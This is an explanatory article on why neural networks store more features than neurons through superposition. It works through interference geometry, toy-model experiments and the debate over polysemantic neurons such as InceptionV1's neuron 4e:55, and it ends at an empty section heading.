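# Why neural networks encode more concepts than they have neurons, and how superposition can produce spurious associations

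## What a polysemantic neuron is, and what would count as a spurious association

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have found such neurons in image and language models. The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern over many neurons. The patterns overlap, so an input that contains one concept also produces a weak signal for concepts it does not contain. In principle, that signal could cause a spurious association, in which the model connects two unrelated things.

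### Neurons and features

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple function to it, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is high. A training procedure, rather than engineers, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out what its neurons respond to.

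The number of neurons in a layer is the layer's width. In a layer of width two, the state for a given input is a pair of numbers, or a point on a plane, and in a layer of width one thousand it is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The space containing these points is the layer's activation space, and each neuron is one of its axes.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is in French" or "contains a dog". This definition is not settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) considers three working definitions and tentatively favours one. It commits more firmly to the view that each feature has a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of amounts, one per neuron. When a feature is present, the network adds that pattern to its activations, scaled by how strongly the feature is present. When several features are present,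 their patterns add up. A later part of the network recovers a feature's value with a readout, which in the simplest case is a weighted sum measuring how far the activations point along the feature's direction.

A feature's direction may run along the axis of a single neuron. If every feature did this, each neuron would have one meaning. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an image classifier with one neuron for the colour red, one for left-facing curves and one for dog snouts. The ReLU may make features more likely to line up with the neuron axes because it acts on each neuron separately, which sets those axes apart from every other direction in the space.

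Some neurons do respond to a single concept. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that each fire for curves in one orientation. As the researchers rotated a picture, one of these neurons gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. But not all researchers expected to find one neuron per concept. As early as 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed concepts spread across many units, according to the history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

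### The neuron for cats and cars

The most famous exception is a neuron in the same network, InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues reported that this neuron, labelled 4e:55, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They generated images that drive it as hard as possible, saw the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and concluded that it was not responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. Neurons like it are a serious obstacle to understanding a network, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

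Their explanation relied on a different observation, which is better evidence for superposition than 4e:55 itself. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network had already separated cars from everything else, difficulty telling cars from dogs does not explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues named this arrangement superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. They suggested it works as long as cars and dogs do not appear together, because a later layer can then still recover which of the two is present.

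In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the essay's authors and now at the interpretability company Goodfire, took back the reading of 4e:55 in a new essay, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata says that he looked again at the familiar grid of cat and car images, spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might show, and saw a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that flames and fox faces activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. These cases support the new reading, since "cats and cars" predicts none of them. A revision of 30 October, described in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge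 Black Box Assumptions*, softens the claim to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. Cammarata's essay has not been peer reviewed.

Cammarata's wider claim is that most neurons have one main meaning. In 2023 he managed to interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, and a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, gave about 90% using a somewhat different count. thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and says several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

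Much of this dispute is about what "unrelated" means. Calling a neuron polysemantic partly means admitting that nobody has found one description that covers everything it fires for. This also affects which associations count as spurious. Suppose a picture of a car slightly raised a network's signal for "cat". On the 2020 reading, this would be an accident of how the network stores concepts. On the 2026 reading, the network would be responding to a shape that actually appears in pictures of both cars and cats.

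### Two claims that need separate evidence

The idea that superposition produces spurious associations combines two claims. The first is that neurons are polysemantic because the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions. The second is that the resulting overlap between features lets unrelated inputs prime one another. Priming here means that an earlier input shifts the model's output toward a concept without giving any reason for the shift.

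Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a layman's version of the priming worry. Let two neurons hold five concepts. An activation of 0.5 on neuron A and 0 on neuron B means "dog"; 1 on A and 0.5 on B means "apple". If "dog" and "heart" are active together, their sum may come out as "apple". (It would if "heart" were 0.5 on both neurons.)

A crowded layer need not have this problem, though. Elhage and colleagues agree that in superposition one active feature looks like other features being slightly active, and they call this false signal interference. They give two reasons why a network can tolerate it. Features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, so collisions are rare. A function such as the ReLU can also filter out small amounts of noise before they go further. If this filtering works well, a layer can be badly overcrowded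 with no visible effect on the model's answers. Conversely, a model can show strange priming in an uncrowded layer because it learned the link from its data.

Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation of it. Cammarata lists others: poor tools, poor descriptions made with those tools, a network that learned badly, and what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to related things as it develops. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw it respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

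Neurons can also be polysemantic because of nothing more than the choice of axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show this with two neurons and two features. Call the features "French" and "dog", with strengths f and g. In the tidy arrangement neuron 1 equals f and neuron 2 equals g. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. The pattern for French becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the pattern for dog becomes (−0.71, 0.71), so that

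neuron 1 = 0.71f − 0.71g
neuron 2 = 0.71f + 0.71g

Both neurons now respond to both features, and activations in this example can be negative. The two directions are still perpendicular. Their overlap is usually measured by the dot product, which multiplies the two patterns entry by entry and adds the results, giving −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. We can read out French by adding 0.71 times neuron 1 to 0.71 times neuron 2. The g terms cancel, leaving f, up to rounding. Someone inspecting one neuron at a time would report two polysemantic neurons, even though the layer has exactly as many features as dimensions and no interference.

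A third feature, "law", has to overlap with at least one of the first two, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Suppose its pattern is (0, 1). Its dot product with French is 0.71, so an English legal text with "law" at strength 1 makes the French readout return 0.71 instead of the correct value, zero, even though "law" uses only neuron 2.

For this reason Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. Under their definition, which comes from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), features are in superposition when their directions overlap but some decoder (any procedure that computes feature values from activations) can still recover each feature to within a stated error. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore cannot show that a layer is overcrowded. That requires knowing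 the directions, which researchers must estimate in a trained network, for instance with sparse autoencoders. These are second networks that break activations down into a large set of candidate directions.

### Telling overlap from learning

Suppose that concept A raises concept B in some model. There are four places the link could have come from.

- **Co-occurrence.** The two appear together in the training data, as "December" and "Christmas" do.
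- **Shared meaning.** Cats and dogs are both pets, and a model that treats them alike in some respects has understood something.
- **Shared wording.** The link runs through letters or words that both contain, and it can be well hidden. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that fired on "pr" and also on gibberish-looking web addresses. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words.
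- **Overlap.** The two feature directions are not perpendicular, and B's readout picks up part of A.

Here, an association is spurious only if it is due to overlap and is supported by neither the training data nor what the concepts mean. This is narrower than common usage. If a model linked cows to grass because most photographs of cows have grass in them, statisticians would also call that link spurious, but it doesn't count as spurious here because the model has learned its data correctly.

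Researchers can rarely see directly which source is responsible, so they have to infer it from signs, four of which point towards overlap.

**The pair never co-occurs in training.** The model then has no direct chance to learn the link. Such pairs can also share neurons with the least interference, as with cars and dogs in InceptionV1. But it is hard to confirm that a pair never co-occurs in a very large body of text, and the model can learn a link through a third concept that co-occurs with both. Concepts that never co-occur may also still have meaning, wording or visual features in common. For example, cat faces and car fronts might never appear in the same photograph and still share a V shape.

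**The effect grows with measured overlap.** In the formula that Shi and colleagues give for a simple readout, each active feature adds its own strength times the overlap to another feature's readout, so doubling the overlap should double the false signal. But a network can also learn overlap from the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of which words occur in passages of text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The directions for seasonal words came to lie near those of the months they co-occur with, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". This overlap affects the readout, but the data fully support the association. Overlap can also be measured incorrectly. The relevant overlap is between A's direction and the direction used to read B, which may differ from the direction in which the network wrote B. A researcher who compares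 only the two written directions can therefore miss an effect of overlap.

**The association differs between training runs.** Training starts from random weights. If the data contain a link, every run can learn it, whereas an arbitrary sharing of space should differ from run to run. A difference between runs is not conclusive, because other things vary too, including which of several learnable patterns a run picks up and how well the researcher's tools find its features. And where the data shape the overlap, as with the months, the same pairs may overlap in every run. Most researchers also cannot afford to train the largest models several times to run this test.

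**It shrinks when the layer is wider.** Shi and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of features of equal length, the smallest possible total overlap falls as width grows and reaches zero once there are as many dimensions as features. But learned overlap also fades with width. In the experiment by Prieto and colleagues, words of similar meaning formed distinct clusters at a width of 200 and weaker ones at 800. The clusters came back at 800 when training penalised large weights. If the association doesn't shrink, that is ambiguous too, because a wider layer may store more features and stay just as crowded.

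The signs are stronger evidence in combination, because different signs rule out different innocent explanations. The link between December and Christmas could well grow with overlap and shrink with width, but a search of the training text would show that the two really do occur together. That search might not explain a link between cats and cars. Retraining from new random weights would be a better test of that link, which should keep coming back because the V shape is in the pictures whatever weights the network starts from.

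## The geometry of overlapping activation patterns

The simplest model of superposition has neurons that are either on or off. If a layer has ten neurons and each concept gets its own, the layer has room for ten concepts. If each concept turns on three neurons instead, the layer has room for 120, the number of ways to choose three neurons out of ten. Each neuron then belongs to 36 patterns, so all ten neurons are polysemantic. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, point out that polysemanticity is unavoidable in any layer that responds to far more features than it has neurons, since the neurons must then respond to more than one feature on average.

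### Patterns of three neurons

Suppose a later part of the network treats a concept as present when all three of its neurons are on. If only one concept is active, this rule makes no mistakes, because the three neurons that are on can form only one pattern of three.

Mistakes start when two concepts are active at once. Suppose concept A is represented by neurons 1, 2 and 3, concept B by neurons 3, 4 and 5, and concept C by neurons 1, 2 and 4. A and B together activate neurons 1 to 5, which include all of C's neurons. These five neurons contain ten patterns of three, including A and B. If all 120 patterns are in use, the other eight represent concepts that are not in the input. This is the simplest model of priming, in which an input containing A and B also appears to contain C, even though C is unrelated to either.

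The spurious activation of C comes from its overlap with each of A and B, not from the neuron that A and B share. If B were neurons 4, 5 and 6, it would share none with A, but the two together would activate six neurons and produce 18 false patterns.

One remedy is to use only patterns that share at most one neuron with each other. A and B can then activate at most two of C's three neurons, so the rule works for any two active concepts. Ten neurons allow at most 13 such patterns, which is still more than the number of neurons but far fewer than 120. Three active concepts can still activate all of C's neurons if each activates a different one.

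A Bloom filter, a compact record of which items belong to a set, also uses overlapping patterns. It sometimes reports an absent item as present, but it never misses a present one. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) lists Bloom filters among the ways a layer can represent many more features than it has neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Pythia, a family of small language models. Three neurons in one layer each fire for the phrase "social security" and for many unrelated phrases. None of them identifies the phrase reliably alone, but the sum of their activations separates it almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tested. Word pairs suit this kind of code because only one pair can end at any given word, so two of these features are never active at the same position. The problem with A, B and C therefore does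 not arise.

### From patterns to directions

Real neurons have graded activations, so the patterns become feature directions. Let the layer have m neurons and d features. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction wᵢ, the layer's activations are

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Suppose that every direction has length one, and that the readout of feature i is the dot product of h with wᵢ. Multiplying this out gives

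reading of feature i = fᵢ + the sum, over all other features j, of fⱼ × (wᵢ · wⱼ)

The correct value is fᵢ, and the sum is the interference. A positive overlap raises the reading, a negative overlap lowers it, and an inactive feature contributes nothing.

The ten-neuron layer fits this formula. If each concept sets its three neurons to 0.58, its pattern has length one, and the overlap of two patterns is the number of neurons they share divided by three. C shares two neurons with A and one with B, so its readout is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, as if it were present. The readout for the pattern made of neurons 1, 3 and 4 is 4/3, the same as for A and B, so no cut-off could accept A and B while rejecting that pattern. No other readout could either, because the patterns 1, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5 together produce the same activations as A and B together.

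A readout can avoid interference by using a different direction from the feature it reads. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.71, 0.71), so their overlap is 0.71. A readout for "cat" along (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", which removes the interference. When there are at least as many dimensions as features, readouts chosen this way can remove all interference, provided that no feature's direction is a combination of the others. With fewer dimensions, they can reduce interference but can't remove it for every combination of features.

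Garg and colleagues also describe a more extreme case, in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and interference is still small. They start from nearly perpendicular directions, then add one long vector to every feature direction and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every readout. The readouts barely respond to the part that the features have in common. This requires long vectors, because when all feature directions and readouts have length one, the readouts can be accurate only if different features are nearly perpendicular. Without that restriction on length, comparing the feature directions alone can suggest interference that is not there. The examples below use the same direction for writing and reading.

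### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

A space of m dimensions can hold only m perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. The standard proof, which Garg and colleagues give, picks directions at random. For each direction, a separate coin toss for every neuron determines whether its entry is +1/√m or −1/√m, so the direction always has length one.

The overlap of two such directions is then the average of m random signs, which is usually close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such an average strays from its expected value, puts the probability that the overlap exceeds e, in either direction, at no more than

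2 × exp(−me²/2)

Among d directions there are fewer than d²/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair overlaps too much cannot be greater than the sum of the probabilities for the separate pairs. (This step is called a union bound.) The probability of failure is therefore below d² × exp(−me²/2). As long as this number is no greater than one, at least one set of coin tosses must succeed, so a suitable set of directions exists for any d up to

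exp(me²/4)

With 1,000 dimensions and a permitted overlap of 0.2, this comes to exp(10), or about 22,000 directions. Doubling the dimensions to 2,000 squares that number, to about 485 million.

The formula gives no useful lower bound for small overlaps or narrow layers. At 1,000 dimensions and an overlap of 0.1, it guarantees only 12 directions, although 1,000 perpendicular ones are available. The bound exceeds 1,000 only when the permitted overlap is above about 0.17. In a layer of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.2, it guarantees a single direction. More directions may fit in each case than this proof can establish.

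The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, limits how small the largest overlap between features can be. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). With 22,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by about 0.031 or more, however well the network arranges them.

### Five features in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons can represent five features as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring features overlap by cos 72° = 0.309, and non-neighbouring features by cos 144° = −0.809. No other arrangement of five unit vectors in a plane has a smaller total squared overlap.

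Suppose only feature 3 is active, at strength 1. Its reading is 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 each read 0.309, and features 1 and 5 each read −0.809. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. To remove the neighbours' positive readings as well, the readout can add a bias, a fixed number, before applying the ReLU. A bias of −0.309 brings features 2 and 4 down to zero and leaves feature 3 at 0.691. Multiplying the output by 1.45 restores feature 3 to 1.

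When features 2 and 4 are active together at strength 1, feature 3 receives 0.309 from each, for a total of 0.618, and still reads 0.309 after the bias. Features 2 and 4 overlap negatively, so each reduces the other to 0.191, which the bias then removes. The output therefore contains only feature 3, which was absent from the input.

| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
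|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.809 → 0 | 0.309 → 0 | 1 → 0.691 | 0.309 → 0 | −0.809 → 0 |
| 2 and 4 | −0.5 → 0 | 0.191 → 0 | 0.618 → 0.309 | 0.191 → 0 | −0.5 → 0 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.5 → 0 | 1.309 → 1 | 1.309 → 1 | −0.5 → 0 | −1.618 → 0 |

*Each cell gives the reading before the bias and ReLU, then the output after them, without the final multiplication by 1.45.*

Two neighbouring features cause no false reading, as the last row shows. Five of the ten possible pairs are neighbours, and each of the other five produces a false reading of the feature between its two members.

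A stronger bias does not solve the problem. A bias of −0.618 would suppress the false feature 3, but it would also suppress every real feature weaker than 0.618, and the output would be all zeros when features 2 and 4 are active together. A more sophisticated readout would not help either, because the directions of features 2 and 4 add up to exactly 0.618 times the direction of feature 3. The layer is therefore in the same state as if feature 3 were present alone at that strength.

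*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with colours. It places red, green and blue in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with a third of full red and no green or blue, then shares a point with a salmon pink that has full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If the code only has to represent colours with at most two of the three components, every point stands for a single colour. Whether a code with more components than dimensions loses information therefore depends on which combinations it has to represent.

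Researchers call a false reading alternating interference when a single active feature causes it, and simultaneous interference when several active features add up to it. In the pentagon, the bias and ReLU remove all alternating interference, but half of all feature pairs still produce simultaneous interference.

### Why sparsity pays for overlap

Whether the pentagon is worth using depends on how often features such as 2 and 4 occur together. Suppose each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. About 20% of inputs then have exactly one active feature, and about 2% have two or more. The pentagon handles the 20% correctly but produces errors on some of the 2%.

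Elhage and colleagues also split a network's average error by the number of active features. As features become rarer, inputs with several active features matter less. On inputs with one active feature, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so it adds no error. This favours arrangements like the pentagon, where the largest overlaps are negative.

Shi and colleagues analyze the tradeoff when two on/off features share one dimension. The features point in opposite directions, so the activation is f₁ − f₂, which is positive when only feature 1 is active and negative when only feature 2 is. If both are active, they cancel, and the activation is zero, just as it is when neither is active. If each feature is independently active with probability p, the average squared error is 2p². Storing only feature 1, with feature 2 always decoded as absent, gives an average squared error of p. For features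 active on 5% of inputs, sharing the dimension therefore cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005. For features active more than half the time, storing only one gives a lower error in this layer.

When many features are active in a wide layer, much of the interference between them cancels, though rarely all of it. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√1000 = 0.032, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. The interference from k active features of strength 1 in m dimensions therefore adds up like the steps of a random walk, to a typical size of √(k/m). For 20 active features in 1,000 dimensions, this is √(20/1000), or about 0.14. If all 20 contributions had the same sign, as an attacker might arrange, the total would be about 0.63.

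The typical reading is small, but with thousands of absent features, some readings will be much larger. The next table assumes 22,000 features with random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and interference that follows a bell curve.

| Active features | Typical interference | Absent features expected to read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | practically none |
| 20 | 0.14 | 4 or 5 |
| 50 | 0.22 | about 280 |
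| 100 | 0.32 | about 1,250 |

The bell curve is a reasonable approximation here. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) compared it with simulations. These had 2 to 24 active features out of 512 to 4,096, in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. Where errors were rare, the predicted error rates were close to the observed ones.

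Vompa also distinguishes interference on absent features, which can make them look present, from interference on active features, which can hide them. There are far more absent features, so false alarms are much more common than misses. With 20 active features in the example above, we should expect four or five false alarms, but there is only about a 0.3% chance that any of the 20 reads below 0.5. A crowded layer like this is much more likely to add a concept than to lose one, and an added concept could cause priming.

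These figures depend on the directions being random. Training can place related features close together, as in the December and Christmas example, and their contributions then no longer cancel.

### What different readouts can recover

Guaranteeing small interference on every input takes a much wider layer than keeping it small on a typical one. We can ensure that k active features never add up to a false reading above some tolerance by keeping every overlap below the tolerance divided by k. For 20 active features and a tolerance of 0.5, each overlap must be below 0.025. By the formula for nearly perpendicular directions, fitting 22,000 features would then take about 64,000 dimensions, almost three times as many as giving each feature its own neuron.

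Vompa proves a weaker guarantee that needs far fewer dimensions. It covers one given set of active features, with directions drawn at random, and allows a small chance of failure. With the same numbers and a 1% chance of failure, about 2,450 dimensions are enough. The required width grows in proportion to k, while the strict guarantee's grows with k squared.

Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement of directions can avoid the square, apart from logarithmic factors, if the readout is linear, meaning that it only takes weighted sums. They show that if the layer is too narrow, some feature's readout must overlap noticeably with at least 2k other features, and at least k of those overlaps must have the same sign. An input that contains just those k features produces a false reading, one beyond the tolerance, even if they have nothing to do with the feature being read. The proof does not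 show that those k features ever occur together in a real sentence or picture.

Adding a bias and a ReLU does not remove this limit. A ReLU never turns a higher reading into a lower output, so if a feature's reading can be higher when the feature is absent than when it is present, no bias can separate the two cases. Garg and colleagues prove that the width needed to handle every input still grows almost as fast as the square of k. The ReLU does help on typical inputs, as it does in the pentagon. For on/off features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that this readout, with suitable directions, identifies the active features on nearly all random inputs as long as the average number of active features stays below roughly m/log d. For a guarantee on every input, the limit is about √m. With 1,000 dimensions and 22,000 features, these limits are around 100 and 32 active features, ignoring constant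 factors.

Sparse optimisation can do better than reading each feature separately. It looks for a complete list of feature values that would produce the observed activations, and chooses the list with the smallest total. Fitting all the values together accounts for interference, because the weak readings that an active feature causes elsewhere can be attributed to that feature. With suitable directions, a width of about k log(d/k) is enough to recover every list of k active features exactly. Doubling the number of active features then roughly doubles the required width, whereas it almost quadruples the width that a linear readout needs.

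Sparse optimisation still fails if the layer encodes too many features for its number of neurons. When features 2 and 4 of the pentagon are active, it returns feature 3 alone, because this gives a total activation of 0.618, which is smaller than the true total of 2.

This search usually takes many steps, so a single network layer cannot easily carry it out. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can carry out such a search over several layers. A language model could therefore hold features that no one-step readout can recover cleanly. Standard sparse autoencoders read features in one step, so a false reading in one is weak evidence that the language model makes the same mistake.

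### Storing features and computing new ones

A network has to compute new features as well as store them, for example by combining "is in French" and "is about law" into "is about French-language law". Adler and Shavit show that computing features can take far more neurons than storing them.

The width needed to store features grows only with the logarithm of their number. By the earlier formula, a million directions with overlaps below 0.2 fit in about 1,400 dimensions, and a billion fit in about 2,100.

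To estimate how many neurons a computation needs, Adler and Shavit count the different tasks a network might have to perform. One of their examples is reordering, in which the network receives a list of features and outputs them in a new order fixed by its weights. Specifying one of the possible orders of a million features takes about 18.5 million bits. A layer with m inputs and m outputs has m² weights, so if each weight holds one bit, the layer needs at least 4,300 neurons to record the order. More bits per weight or a few more layers would reduce this minimum, but it would still grow roughly with the square root of the number of features. Going from a million features to a billion multiplies it by about 39. Overlapping directions reduce the number of neurons needed to represent the features, but not the number of bits the weights need to specify the task.

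The same argument applies to pairs of features, such as French and law. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes any chosen list of such pairs without error, using slightly more neurons than their lower limit. The construction assumes that very few features are active at once, and the number of neurons it needs more than doubles with each additional active feature.

The lower limit applies to a network design that must be able to perform any task in the family, given the right weights. A network built for one task can be smaller. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that computes every possible pair, so it need not record which pairs to compute. Each neuron receives a random selection of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires when two of its features are active but not when only one is. A later layer detects "French and law" by averaging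 the outputs of all the neurons that receive both features. Those neurons also fire when any other two of their features are active, so the method works only if few features are active at once.

Hänni and colleagues also found that suitable random networks make all these pairs readable without any training. Being able to read "French and law" from a layer therefore does not show that the network learned this combination or uses it.

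Mathematicians chose the weights used in these proofs. Training instead adjusts weights in many small steps, and it can settle on a worse arrangement than the best one. Elhage and colleagues found the pentagon in small trained networks, but they had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest error.

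## Small networks trained under controlled conditions

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large model, so researchers who want to find out how training arranges features start with toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial data. They choose the features themselves, so they can see exactly which ones overlap, and they can change one property of the data at a time to find out what causes the overlap.

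### The original toy model

Elhage and colleagues designed the experiment that most later work builds on. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a higher S means sparser features. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct the original list. If x is the input and x′ the reconstruction,

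h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights whose columns are the feature directions. Wᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it wrote it. The vector b contains one bias per feature. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the average over all inputs of

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which the experimenters set so that errors on some features count more in the loss than errors on others. The loss contains no term for overlap, so training produces overlapping features only if they improve the reconstruction.

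A network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance stored more features when each was active less often. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, it stored four features in two pairs, with opposite directions within each pair, and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. In a larger network with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features were the first to share dimensions as sparsity increased.

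A version without the ReLU stored only the m most important features, however sparse the features were. Shi and colleagues describe the simplest case, two features stored in one dimension. A readout without a ReLU leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained, while a readout with one recovers both almost perfectly if they are sparse enough.

To explain the difference, Elhage and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. Without the ReLU, it behaves roughly like

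Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features at full length, and the second grows with every overlap. Without a ReLU, the gain from an extra feature never exceeds the cost of the interference. With a ReLU, and one feature active at strength 1, the second sum becomes

Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)²

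This is why, as in the pentagon, negative overlaps cost nothing and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones.

However, a network can avoid positive overlaps only for a limited number of features. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all lie at least 90 degrees apart, and m opposite pairs reach that limit. Two dimensions can therefore hold four such features, which is the number the network stored at 80% sparsity. When it stored a fifth, some overlaps had to be positive.

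This limit matters for priming because a layer can store up to twice as many features as it has dimensions without any false alarms, provided that training finds a good arrangement. If no two directions overlap positively, active features add either zero or a negative amount to an absent feature's reading, so the absent feature never appears to be present, however many others are active. The network can still fail to detect features that are present, for example when both members of an opposite pair are active and cancel out.

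### Sharp transitions

Elhage and colleagues found that networks switch abruptly between dropping a feature, storing it with overlap and giving it its own dimension. They studied this in networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. For each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

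Extending the earlier calculation for two on/off features to features of varying strength and importance shows why the change is abrupt. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p, that the first has importance 1, and that the second has a lower importance I. If the network drops the second feature and always outputs its average value, the expected loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores both features in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are active, and the expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing the dimension is better when

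p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

The threshold is about 57% for two equally important features, and it falls to 16% if the second is a tenth as important as the first. Each of these two arrangements is better on one side of the threshold, so the best weight for the second feature jumps directly from 0 to −1. The trained networks showed similarly sharp boundaries.

The same jumps appeared in a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The network stored more features as they became sparser, but over a wide range of sparsity it stayed at two features per dimension, arranged in opposite pairs. During training, individual features also jumped between arrangements, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did.

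### Measuring a feature's share of the space

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. They call this the feature's capacity:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature that overlaps with no other and 0 for a feature that the network does not represent. The capacities of the features in a layer add up to at most the layer's number of dimensions.

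Each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 1/2.5 = 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, so the pentagon uses both dimensions fully.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
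| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |

*Arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found in trained networks, for features of length one.*

Capacity is a poor guide to false alarms because its formula squares the overlaps between features, which discards their sign. A feature in an opposite pair has only half a dimension, but its partner never makes it appear present because their overlap is negative. Most of the shared capacity in the pentagon also comes from negative overlaps.

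Scherlis and colleagues also worked out how a network should divide its capacity among features to minimize its loss. Features that share dimensions should each have enough capacity that a little more would reduce the loss by the same amount for any of them. A feature should get its own dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than that amount even when the feature already has full capacity, and it should get no capacity if the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

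They derived exact results for a network whose task is to add up the squares of its input features, each multiplied by its importance vᵢ. The network has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is

(k − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the second sum again runs over pairs of different features. The number k is the kurtosis, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large.

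Scherlis and colleagues attribute the second sum to "hallucinated correlations". If one neuron receives features 1 and 2, its output (x₁ + x₂)² contains the term 2x₁x₂, so the network responds to the combination of the two features even though the correct answer depends on each separately. This association is spurious in the strict sense because the experimenters know that the data contain no such link.

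Training leaves these errors in place when features are sparse. For a feature that is active with probability p and always has the same size, positive or negative, the kurtosis is 1/p. If p is 1%, the first sum has a weight of 99 and the second a weight of 2. Sharing has no benefit in this network when the kurtosis is 3 or less, which for such features means being active on at least a third of inputs. Practical networks rarely square their inputs, but Scherlis and colleagues found that the theory also predicted the behaviour of small two-layer networks with other activation functions.

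### Features that occur together

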